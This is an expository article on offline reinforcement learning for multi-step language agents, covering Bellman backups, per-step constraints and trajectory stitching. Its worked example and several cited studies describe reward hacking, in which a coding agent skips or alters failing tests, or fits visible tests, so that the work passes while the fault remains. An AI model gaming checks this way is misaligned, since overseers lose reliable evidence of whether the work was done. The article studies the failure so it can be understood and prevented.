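# Trajectory stitching in offline reinforcement learning for multi-step language agents

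## Training language agents from logged interactions

A language agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses what to do as well as what to write. It may search the web, run code, query a database or message a customer, then read the result and choose again. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving such choices using rewards, which are numbers that score how well things went. The agent usually learns by practising, but in offline reinforcement learning the learner gets a fixed log of past interactions, produced by people or other programs, and must use that log alone to learn to act better than the behaviour recorded in it.

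Developers of offline methods commonly add a per-step limit, a rule or penalty that keeps each action close to those likely in the logged data. The limit applies to each action separately, although an agent takes a long sequence of them. An offline learner can also join parts of different logged sessions into a sequence that no single session contains, which researchers call trajectory stitching.

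### The agent loop

An agent that handles complaints for an online shop might receive a message from a customer whose lamp arrived broken. This message is the agent's first observation. The agent calls a tool to look up the order, and the tool returns a record showing one lamp, priced at 40 euros and delivered on Tuesday. That record is the next observation. The agent asks for a photograph, and the customer sends one. The agent then calls the refund tool. After the tool confirms the refund, the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

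Each thing the agent does is an action. Everything it has seen and done so far is the history, and the complete sequence from the first message to the end of the case, with any rewards, is a trajectory. The state is whatever the learner treats as sufficient for choosing the next action. For language agents this is often the full history, because an early remark can matter much later and the agent never sees the whole situation. For example, it may not know whether the customer dropped the lamp himself. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, therefore describes the agent's task as a partially observable decision process, in which observations reveal only some of the underlying facts.

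A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The designer chooses what counts as one action. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) treats every token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete utterance as an action. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate GitHub, Notion and the database PostgreSQL, and defines an action as a stretch of written reasoning plus a tool call. A limit on each action therefore applies to every token of a sixty-token reply under the first definition, but to the reply as a whole under the second.

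Rewards vary as much. Zhang and colleagues allow for a reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. Verma and colleagues subtract one point for every step until the task is done, so solutions with fewer steps score higher. In the shop, the reward might be 1 if the customer is satisfied at the end and 0 if not.

Most steps earn nothing by themselves. Asking for the photograph is useful only because of what it leads to, and the notion of value captures this. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy to the end. It obeys a simple recursion:

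Q(s, a) = expected [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy takes there, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. A Bellman backup moves the estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right. Over many backups, the good ending of a case raises the value of the refund, then of the request for a photograph, then of the order lookup.

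### Practice or logs

In online training, the current policy attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the learner uses the scores to update the policy, which then makes new attempts. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the scores of several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more probable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline training as learning the best possible policy from a static dataset, with no contact with the environment until training is over. The people, programs or models that chose the logged actions are together called the behaviour policy.

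Training on logged interactions can be cheaper and safer than letting an agent practise on a live system, where practising refunds means paying out real money. Lyu and colleagues list charges, rate limits and irreversible changes to production data as problems with repeated trials on real applications. They add that agents trained in simulators do worse on the real platform. Levine and colleagues point out that practising conversation requires live people, while companies whose staff already talk to customers can record those conversations. In medicine, they consider it unacceptable to let a half-trained policy treat patients. In *LMRL Gym*, a set of test tasks for language agents, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) cite the large number of written interactions on the internet as the reason offline learning suits language models.

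The simplest way to use a log is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. Training makes the logged actions more probable and ignores rewards, so the agent copies mistakes along with good moves. Levine and colleagues review a known result that even when the log gives the correct action for every state in it, the imitator's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. This is because one mistake puts the agent in a situation the log does not cover, where it makes another. If the agent can practise and receive the correct action for the states it actually reaches, this number grows only linearly.

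Filtered imitation keeps only the sessions that went well. This removes many bad examples but also many useful ones, since a failed session may contain nine sensible steps and one mistake. To recover the useful steps, Lyu and colleagues had a language model infer what each logged session had actually accomplished, then weighted each action by how informative it was about that accomplishment. Their 32-billion-parameter model completed 9.5% of test tasks before training, 12.3% after filtered imitation and 18.2% after the weighted version. The gain is small in absolute terms, and scores on GitHub and Notion move in steps of about 3.6 points, which suggests about 28 tasks for each application. The method is still a form of imitation, since it never estimates what would follow from a different choice.

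Fully offline training with learned values remains largely a research method. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model post-training, uses the term reinforcement learning only for online methods, because these predominate at the frontier, including for agents. It also finds a shift towards combining online reinforcement learning with imitation. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) follows a typical recipe, in which the model first imitates filtered trajectories and then trains on outcomes with online reinforcement learning. Logs are therefore very widely used in the imitation stage. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), this stage runs no tools and takes every tool result from recorded expert sessions.

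Much work falls between the two extremes. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes learning from conversations logged between one deployment and the next. *COBALT* (2026) trains a model on programming tasks by having it write only the next turn of a recorded session and learn from that turn's immediate reward. Cost is still an argument for staying offline. Verma and colleagues call online training over many turns prohibitively expensive for large models. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) turns expert sessions into preferences between actions at individual steps. With this method, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on a test of retail customer service, up from 21.7% with imitation and as good as the same model trained with GRPO.

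### Why untested actions look good

A learner that wants to improve on the log has to ask what would have happened had someone acted differently. The standard way to do this, Q-learning, replaces the policy's own next action in the Bellman backup with the best available one:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum over possible next steps can select an action whose value is overestimated. Suppose that, once the photograph has arrived, the log shows two next steps: a refund, which satisfied 70% of customers, and a replacement, which satisfied 60%. Their values are about 0.7 and 0.6. But the network also estimates a value for every message and tool call that nobody tried, such as closing the case without a word or posting the customer a spare bulb, and these estimates are guesses. Guesses that are too low do little harm, because the maximum excludes them. Among thousands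 of guesses, however, some will be too high. If the spare bulb is valued at 0.9, the maximum selects it. The next backup copies 0.9 into the value of asking for a photograph, and the one after that copies it into the value of looking up the order.

An agent that can practice during training corrects this error by posting a few bulbs. Customers complain, and the estimate falls. When the agent learns only from a fixed log, it never posts a bulb during training, so the estimate isn't corrected.

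Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and isolated it by training two agents at the same time on a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same data. The only difference was that one agent generated the data by acting, while the other only learned from it. The passive agent did far worse in every trial. In another run, they gave the learner a million steps from an expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a different simulated robot in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues, and a larger dataset does not generally prevent the collapse.

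These robots have only a few joints, but the same problem can arise in text, because it requires only a large number of untested actions, and language has an enormous number. Snell and colleagues encountered a version of it. Their model of the logged data gave small but nonzero probabilities to extremely unlikely tokens, whose value estimates could be wrong, so they added a training term that lowers those estimates.

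The remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in that state. This keeps the refund and the replacement in the comparison and excludes the spare bulb. It is also the original reason for per-step limits, some of which are strict and others only penalties.

Fujimoto and colleagues argued that a policy should visit both states and actions similar to those in the data, and they listed reaching familiar states as a separate aim. They put closeness of actions first because without it no estimate of later steps can be trusted. Levine and colleagues explain why many later methods could constrain actions alone. During training, the learner evaluates only states from the log, so only the action can be unfamiliar, and limiting it is enough to keep the value estimates sound. Once deployed, the agent's own actions affect which states it reaches, and these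 can drift away from the logged ones. Limiting actions also restrains this drift, but Levine and colleagues describe the guarantee they cite for it as very loose.

### Rewards that miss the point

Per-step limits are now also used against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy reward but does badly by the designers' real aim. A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for that aim, and training rarely rewards the aim itself. For example, the shop wants fair settlements at a tolerable cost, but it measures how many customers click "satisfied". An agent that refunds everybody would score well on this measure without achieving what the shop wants.

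The best-known current cases are coding agents, which are usually rewarded when a hidden set of tests passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to earn this reward without doing the work, including retrieving the original human fix, altering the tests, and fitting the program to any visible tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems even frontier coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

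Limiting an agent's actions can help prevent reward hacking. Designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks their aim under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a reasonable score for a traffic controller. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of such a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. An agent that stays near the base policy therefore stays where the proxy is informative. Developers who train chat models on human preferences already apply this idea by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new model's probabilities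 and the old model's.

The same penalty can guard against both overestimated values and reward hacking, so the two problems are easy to confuse. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance superficial, because offline learners suffer from gaps in the data, whereas reward hacking comes from a wrong reward. A penalty that removes every overestimate still leaves the learner with accurate values of the proxy reward. If the proxy favours refunding everybody, an accurate learner will discover this, because the log contains refunds.

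### Familiar steps, unfamiliar sequences

The limit would prevent reward hacking only if familiar actions added up to familiar behaviour. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each action and each environment response. Suppose an agent takes thirty steps, each of which the behaviour policy would have taken one time in five. No single step is unusual, but the chance that the behaviour policy would have made all thirty choices is about one in 10²¹, even if the environment had responded identically throughout. That figure alone is weak evidence of unfamiliar behaviour, because every long conversation is improbable in its details, including those in the log. It is more informative to compare how often the trained agent produces such a sequence with how often the behaviour policy would.

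*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind for agents trained online. On computer-terminal tasks, a trained agent's actions were only slightly more surprising under the original, untrained model than that model's own actions, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20 against 10.25. Over whole successful trajectories, however, the summed log-ratio between the trained and the original model reached about 228, against 26 for the original model's own successes. If the logarithms are natural, the trained agent gives such a trajectory roughly 10⁹⁹ times the probability the original model does. Some of the gap may come from changes in the agent's written reasoning, which the sum includes and the per-action figure does not. These agents also did not learn from a fixed log, but the result makes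 it unsafe to assume that a sequence is familiar because every action in it is.

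## How offline learners combine parts of different trajectories

The agents that Zhu and colleagues measured had reached unusual sequences by practising. An offline learner can reach such sequences by stitching.

### What counts as stitching

Suppose two logged trajectories pass through the same state s. One has the beginning x and the ending y, and the other has the beginning x′ and the ending y′:

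x → s → y

x′ → s → y′

The trajectory x → s → y′ is stitched if the log contains each of its transitions (a state, an action and the next state) but not the whole trajectory. A long trajectory can be stitched together at many states.

Researchers also use "stitching" more loosely. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) separates three abilities that go by this name. The first is finding a good but rare path with less data, by assembling further examples of it from pieces. The second is evaluating policies other than the one that produced the log, and improving the learner's own policy several times over. The third is connecting states that never occur together in one trajectory, and never would, however much more data were collected in the same way. The definition above covers only the third, which the paper calls combinatorial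 generalisation. The paper tests for it by training a learner on pairs of a state and a goal that occur within one trajectory, then testing it on pairs that occur only in separate trajectories.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats being unable to stitch as the same thing as being unable to outperform the policies that produced the data. That is too broad, because a learner can outperform those policies without joining parts of different trajectories.

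### The skipped test

A coding agent might work on a project with a suite of automatic tests. At the end of a session, it scores 1 if it submits its work and the suite passes, and 0 otherwise. The suite ignores any test marked as skipped.

The log contains 1,000 sessions, of which 400 start in state F, where one test fails. In 320 of these, the agent attempts a repair and submits the result, and half of those sessions score 1. In the other 80, the agent marks the failing test as skipped, which takes it to state S, where one test is skipped and the rest pass. It then hands the work to a person and scores 0. The remaining 600 sessions start in S because somebody had skipped a test earlier, and in all 600 the agent submits and scores 1.

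| State | Action | Sessions | Share of actions in that state | Average score of those sessions | Value after repeated backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | attempt a repair | 320 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | skip the test | 80 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| S | submit | 600 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| S | hand over | 80 | 12% | 0 | 0 |

In one-step improvement, the learner estimates how well each logged action turned out under the behaviour policy, then prefers the best one, without repeating the process. The simplest estimate is the average score of the sessions that contain the action. By that estimate, a repair is worth 0.5 and skipping is worth 0, so the learner always attempts a repair. Starting from F, it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with the behaviour policy's 40% in the log, even though every sequence it produces is already in the log.

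Repeated Bellman backups give a different answer. Take the discount factor as 1, and note that no reward arrives before the end of a session. The actions that end a session get their values directly from the scores:

Q(S, submit) = 1, Q(S, hand over) = 0, Q(F, repair) = 0.5

The best available value in S is therefore 1. Skipping earns nothing by itself and leads to S, so the next backup gives

Q(F, skip) = 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

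Skipping now beats repairing. The trained agent skips the failing test, submits, and scores 1 every time, with the fault still in the code.

Each of the two actions is common in its state, at 20% and 88%, but the log never contains them in sequence. If the choices in F and S were independent, 17.6% of the sessions that start in F would contain the sequence, or about 70 of the 400. None do, because the log mixes two kinds of session. Agents that skipped a test always handed over, so every submission from S came from an agent that had skipped nothing. Pooling all the actions taken in S discards this distinction. Joining the two actions also depends on treating S as the same state however the agent reached it, which a learner that conditions on the full history would not do.

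Plain imitation of the pooled log also stitches trajectories, but without favouring good results. Ghugare and colleagues cite a classical theorem that such an imitator visits each state as often, on average, as the mixture of policies it copied, and show that it can still visit different combinations of states. In the example, the imitator skips and submits in about 71 of 400 sessions from F, but it also hands over in about 71 of the 600 sessions that start in S, which never happens in the log. Its average score is still 0.76, the same as the log's. Backups make the learner favour the joins that score well.

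### One round of improvement or many

The value of 0 for skipping comes from averaging the final scores of whole sessions. A one-step learner can instead estimate values with backups that average over the behaviour policy's actions in the next state. It would then value S at 600/680, or 0.88, assign the same value to skipping, and choose to skip after a single round of improvement. Ghugare and colleagues make the general point that SARSA, whose backups use the action the policy actually took next, can connect states from separate trajectories just as Q-learning can. The join therefore comes from passing values through a shared state and doesn't require taking a maximum.

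Repeating the improvement step matters when the useful continuation is rare. Suppose only 60 sessions had started in S, instead of 600. The average value of S would then be 60/140, or 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 for a repair, so after one round of improvement the agent would still choose to repair. A learner that repeats the process first finds that submitting is the better action in S. It then raises the value of S to 1, which in turn raises the value of skipping. In a long task, further rounds can pass the higher value back to earlier states through several joins.

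A learner can stitch trajectories without using the value of an action nobody took. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Snell and colleagues adapted to language, replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. With equal penalties, the value of S in the original log is the ordinary average, 0.88. If low estimates are penalised nine times as heavily, it is about 0.985. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a closely related loss that the estimate approaches the largest value among the logged actions as the imbalance between the two penalties grows.

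*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) classifies IQL as a one-step method because it derives a policy from its values only once, at the end. The term can mislead, since IQL can still stitch trajectories. Its repeated backups carry the near-maximum value from state to state before it derives the policy.

### Why copying successful sessions misses the join

Filtered imitation keeps the 760 sessions that scored 1. It discards all 80 sessions in which the agent skipped a test, which contain the only examples of moving from F to S. In the sessions that remain, the agent in F always attempts a repair, so the imitator does too.

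Return-conditioned learning keeps every session. It labels each action with the total reward that followed it, called the return-to-go, and trains a network to predict the action from the state and this label. In use, the operator asks for a high return, and the network produces the actions that went with high returns in the log. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that results from unlimited data as

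π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the behaviour policy and g is the requested return. In F, sessions score 1 with probability 0.4 overall, 0.5 after a repair and 0 after a skip. Requesting a score of 1 therefore gives repairing a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1 and skipping a probability of 0.2 × 0 / 0.4 = 0. The label on a skip records what happened later in the same session, when the agent handed over.

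An operator could get the stitched sequence by asking for a score of 0 in F and then a score of 1 in S. The agent would skip one time in three and then submit. But only someone who already knew about the join would make this request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the same oddity in their three-state example, where no target makes the agent take the best path more than half the time. Changing the requested score partway fails for a network that reads the whole history, because no logged session that began with a skip scored 1.

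More data of the same kind would not help. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) proves that the failure can persist even when every action has a predictable result and the log contains every action in every state. For any return-conditioned learner that sees only the current state, there is a task where it scores at least half a point below the best possible, when each step earns at most one point. Two tasks with different rewards can produce identical sets of states, actions and returns-to-go, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the training data.

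Return-conditioning can require a very large number of samples even where it works in principle. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a four-state task with H steps in which the learner needs on the order of 10^(H/2) samples before any target return makes it prefer the better first action. For thirty steps, that is 10^15 samples. The learner needs this many because it relies on complete trajectories with high returns, while backups need only the individual transitions.

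Researchers persist with alternatives to backups because backups require a network that can represent the result of every backup, not just the final values. This requirement is called Bellman completeness. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which a simple value network must grow in proportion to the number of states to meet it, while a return-conditioned network of constant size can represent the best policy.

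### Tests with simulated movement

Brandfonbrener and colleagues examined whether neural networks might stitch in practice, despite the theory, by generalising to returns absent from their training data. They simulated a point moving around a plane with a wall, and gave a reward only in a goal region. In their stitch-easy dataset, some trajectories run upwards from the starting region, and others run from the left side to the goal. To reach the goal from the starting region, an agent must go up and then switch to the second kind of trajectory. The stitch-hard dataset adds trajectories that go right from the starting region, which makes right the most common first move.

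On stitch-easy, RvS, a return-conditioned network that sees only the current state, did almost as well as the methods based on backups and better than filtered imitation. Decision Transformer, which is also return-conditioned but reads the trajectory's history, failed completely. It kept reproducing the trajectories that begin at the start and continue to the top.

RvS also failed on stitch-hard, doing no better than filtered imitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that its earlier success had little to do with the requested return. RvS had copied the usual first move, which happened to lead to the right place. The plain imitator stitched by accident in the same way, and this stitching disappears when a distracting action is more common than the useful one.

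TD3+BC also struggled on stitch-hard, even though it uses backups. It also penalizes departures from the logged actions, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that this penalty and unstable training together caused the poor result. If they are right, keeping a policy close to common actions can prevent it from joining trajectories when the join depends on a less common action. However, the experiments are small, use artificial data, and do not isolate the penalty's effect.

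Standard benchmarks turned out to be a poor test of stitching. D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, includes mazes meant to test it, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training trajectories, so an agent could do well without stitching. They collected new data for the same mazes, confining each data-collecting policy to its own region, and tested agents on routes between regions. Both RvS and Decision Transformer struggled. Ten times as much data improved Decision Transformer only slightly, and extra layers made no difference.

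### Adding stitching to supervised methods

Later work has mostly tried to add the missing information about joins while keeping the stability of supervised training. Ghugare and colleagues take a logged action that led towards some goal, find a state similar to that goal in another trajectory, and relabel the action with a goal that the other trajectory reached afterwards. In the coding example, the equivalent would be to label a skip with the score of a session that later submitted from S. The relabelling improved RvS on five of the six mazes, and success rose by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten tasks. The method requires a reliable measure of which states are similar.

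Zhou and colleagues instead train one model of the environment and another of the behaviour policy, use both to generate new trajectories, and apply return-conditioned learning to those trajectories. On the coding log, this method would produce the skip-and-submit sequence in about 71 of every 400 simulated sessions from F, giving the return-conditioned learner examples to copy.

Another approach, from Liu and colleagues, is to change the requested return-to-go at each step to the best that any logged trajectory achieved from the current state. The agent can then switch to a trajectory that did better from the same point. This is still not enough for the skipped test, because the best logged score from F is 1 and only repairs produced it, so the agent repairs. Liu and colleagues also give a version that looks several steps ahead and carries the best result back over those steps, which is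 close to what backups do. They prove that with enough steps, this version can find the best policy the data supports.

Lei and colleagues condition on the highest estimated value instead of the highest logged return. In their example, two trajectories cross at one state, and only one continues to the goal. The agent starts on the other trajectory, and they value its first move at one half because half of the data at the crossing goes on to the goal. This estimate already combines the two trajectories, since it pools what happened after the crossing. Counting only what followed within the same trajectory would give zero, as it does for skipping the test. Conditioning on values therefore helps only if the value estimates already combine trajectories.

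Return-conditioned transformers still have this problem. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes a case in which one trajectory begins well and another ends well, but the model cannot switch between them because it cannot adjust its target return where they meet. *QHyer* (2026) compares individual routes through a maze that requires stitching. IQL reached the goal, while a sequence model called LSDT set off in the right direction but stopped in the middle corridor. These single plotted routes are only illustrations, but they agree with the earlier experiments.

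The best log for a stitching learner need not come from the best agents, because backups can use a good step from a bad session. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained an offline learner to schedule factory jobs. Policies trained on schedules from a simple random rule outperformed those trained on schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. The random data covered more combinations of states and actions, and this coverage mattered more than the quality of whole schedules. Scheduling is a favourable case, though, because every step earns a reward that matches the final objective exactly, and all schedules for a given problem have the same number of steps. Language agents often get a single score at the end of a session, and their sessions can differ greatly in length.

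### Untested actions, invented segments and generalisation

Stitching differs from taking an untested action. In the online shop, the high value of posting a spare bulb was a guess about an action nobody had tried. In the coding example, the value of skipping is based on 80 observed moves from F to S and 600 observed submissions from S. That value of 1 is correct if submitting from S works the same way however the agent got there.

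Some researchers also use "trajectory stitching" to mean adding artificial segments to the data. DiffStitch generates a bridge between a low-reward trajectory and a high-reward one, even if the two share no states. It first estimates how many steps the bridge needs. A diffusion model, which produces data by gradually removing noise, then fills in the intermediate states, and other networks supply the actions and rewards. Finally, a learned model of the environment predicts each next state, and the method discards the bridge if the predictions differ too much from the generated states.

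Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASTRO* that earlier methods of this kind can connect states that the agent cannot move between, such as two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall. Their method instead measures distance by the estimated number of steps between two states. It also looks for connections that the behaviour policy would not have made. It improved performance on OGBench, a demanding set of offline tasks, by an average of 32.7% across several learning algorithms.

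A bridge of this kind contains unobserved transitions, so it falls outside the strict definition. Its value depends on the accuracy of the models that generated it. The skip-and-submit sequence needs no such model because every transition in it comes from the log.

Stitching is harder to distinguish from a network's general ability to recombine what it has learned. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that trajectories in realistic tasks almost never pass through the same state. They distinguish exact stitching, at a shared state, from generalised stitching, where the end of one piece only resembles the start of the next. For the coding agent, generalised stitching might join a session that skipped one test to one that started with a different test skipped. The join depends on the network giving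 the two states similar values.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested both kinds with an agent that moves boxes on a grid. For exact stitching, the agent practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two familiar stages. A learner with backups was nearly perfect with one box but failed every time with four. Many failures began when the agent carried a box towards the final quarter too early, which produced an arrangement of boxes it had never seen. Even with one box, Monte Carlo learners, which estimate values from the actual results of whole trajectories without backups, did much worse in the new task than in training.

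In the test of generalised stitching, the agent practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo learners did nearly as well on this task as in training. Enlarging the value network improved performance on the new task considerably, and mattered more than whether the learner used backups. This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues, who found that a larger Decision Transformer stitched no better, but the set-ups differ a great deal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a network that estimates values, and their agents practised online for 500 million steps.

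Language models already recombine familiar material in new ways, so an agent that performs a sequence absent from its log may have learned it through backups or may have generalised. To tell which, an experimenter would have to train the same model on the same log without backups and see whether the sequence still appears.

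## Limits on each action and the model they are measured against

Stitching by backups relies on per-step limits to keep guesses about untested actions out of the value estimates. These limits take four main forms. In the formulas below, π is the policy being trained, β is the behaviour policy, and π₀ is the reference policy, the learned model used in place of β in practice.

### Strict support and probability thresholds

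The weakest rule, strict support, bars only what the behaviour policy would never do:

π(a | s) = 0 whenever β(a | s) = 0

The learner may choose freely among the remaining actions. Something the behaviour policy did once in a thousand visits can become what the new policy always does. Applying the rule to the backup gives the support-restricted Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected [ r + γ · max over a′ with β(a′ | s′) > 0 of Q(s′, a′) ]

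The backups in the coding example already obeyed this equation, because they used only logged actions.

A probability threshold raises the bar from zero to a small number ε:

π(a | s) = 0 whenever β(a | s) < ε

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, prefer this rule to keeping the whole distribution of actions close to the log's. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, a policy kept close to it must do the same, even when the log contains enough to learn a much better one. A high threshold ε may exclude the best action, while a low one admits actions with too few examples to estimate their value reliably.

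The threshold can also be relative. The method in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) keeps an action if its probability exceeds a set fraction of the most likely action's. In state F of the coding log, the ratio for skipping the test is 0.25 (20% against 80%), so a fraction of 0.2 permits skipping and a fraction of 0.3 forbids it. The original method of Fujimoto and colleagues draws several candidate actions from a model of the log and takes the one with the highest value, without an explicit cut-off. With a single candidate, this is imitation. With ten, skipping would be among the candidates 89% of the time, and an action with a probability of 1% about 10% of the time.

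Under all these rules, the learner cannot find the best action in a state if the behaviour policy never takes it there, however large the log, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Researchers still disagree about how tight the limit should be. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls current methods excessively conservative and proposes a new method that constrains only the policy's support.

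### A price instead of a ban

A KL penalty lets the agent do almost anything but charges for it. In the form that Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, set out, the learner maximises

expected sum over steps t of γᵗ · [ r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

where λ sets the price and the divergence in each state s is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over a of π(a | s) · log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

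A policy that always takes one particular action has a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of 1/π₀ for that action, measured in nats. The penalty is 1.6 nats for always skipping the test in F and 0.13 nats for always submitting in S. For an action with a reference probability of one in a million, it is 13.8 nats. The penalty is infinite only when the reference probability is exactly zero, so it completely rules out only the actions that strict support forbids.

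The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

π(a | s) is proportional to π₀(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

Here Q includes the penalties the agent will incur later. If the reference policy matches the proportions in the coding log, the agent skips the test 28% of the time when λ is 1, 38% when λ is 0.5 and 97% when λ is 0.1. The stitched sequence becomes more common as λ falls, and no value of λ rules it out.

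Because the penalty is an average, it can also miss rare but extreme behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They prove that some policy can then get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while doing no better by the true aim than the original model. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but occasionally produces an output with a huge, mistaken score. If the reward has light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in average reward.

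The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. In one calculation, a policy that 1% of the time used the highest-scoring text they could find had a divergence of 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. The problem also cannot arise with a bounded score, such as the 0 or 1 in the coding example, though a bounded score can still be wrong, as it is when the agent skips the test.

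### The implicit limit of implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) that implicit Q-learning can approximate the support-restricted equation without a list of permitted actions, because its expectile uses only the values of logged actions.

The ordinary mean of some values x is the number m with the smallest average squared distance from them. An expectile weights the distances unequally. It is the m that minimises

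average of w · (x − m)², where w = τ if x is above m, and 1 − τ if x is below

At τ = 0.5, this is the mean. At τ = 0.9, each unit of distance above m counts nine times as much as a unit below, so m moves up. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the learned values approach the solution of the support-restricted equation.

For actions worth either 1 or 0, where a share p of the logged actions is worth 1, the expectile is

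m = τp / [ τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p) ]

In the variant of the coding log where only 60 of 140 agents in S submitted, the mean value of S is 0.43, too low to make skipping look better than a repair worth 0.5. At τ = 0.9, the expectile is 0.87, so skipping looks better. But if only 1% of agents in S had submitted, the expectile at the same τ would be 0.08, and τ would have to exceed 0.99 for skipping to look better. In practice, the expectile works like a soft threshold, because a good action raises the value of a state much only if it is common enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the result as the value of better-than-average actions.

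The method needs two separate estimates:

V(s) = the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over the logged actions in s

Q(s, a) = the ordinary average of r + γ · V(s′)

Averaging over outcomes before taking the expectile over actions keeps the learner from overvaluing actions that sometimes succeed by luck. A repair in F succeeds half the time, so averaging gives it the correct value of 0.5. If the learner took the expectile over outcomes as well as actions, it would value the repair at 0.9 when τ is 0.9, as if the agent could choose the outcome.

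The limit applies when the learner turns these values into a policy. It imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp[(Q − V)/λ], so an action that nobody took has no weight. With unlimited data, the resulting policy is proportional to β · exp(Q/λ), the same form as under a KL penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and a setting equivalent to λ = 0.1 for their hardest mazes. On the original coding log, those settings would produce an agent that skips the test about 97% of the time. Snell and colleagues' version for language applies the same weights to the reference model's token probabilities when the agent runs.

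In four medium and large D4RL mazes, implicit Q-learning scored between 40 and 71 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while a one-step method scored at most 0.3. The gap shows that repeated backups help, but it is weaker evidence of stitching because of the flaw Ghugare and colleagues found in D4RL's mazes.

### The same limits for two different logs

Each of the four rules takes a state and an action as input, not a sequence. Suppose the endings of the coding sessions were shuffled, so that agents in S submitted or handed over regardless of how they got there. About 71 of the 80 agents that skipped a test would then submit, where none did before. The shares of actions in F and S would stay the same, and so would every threshold, penalty and expectile computed from them. These limits therefore cannot distinguish a log in which agents often skip a test and then submit from one in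 which they never do.

A limit that uses the full history as its state takes earlier actions into account, because it can depend on how often agents submit after skipping a test themselves. But it still applies only to the next action and doesn't add up small departures over a session.

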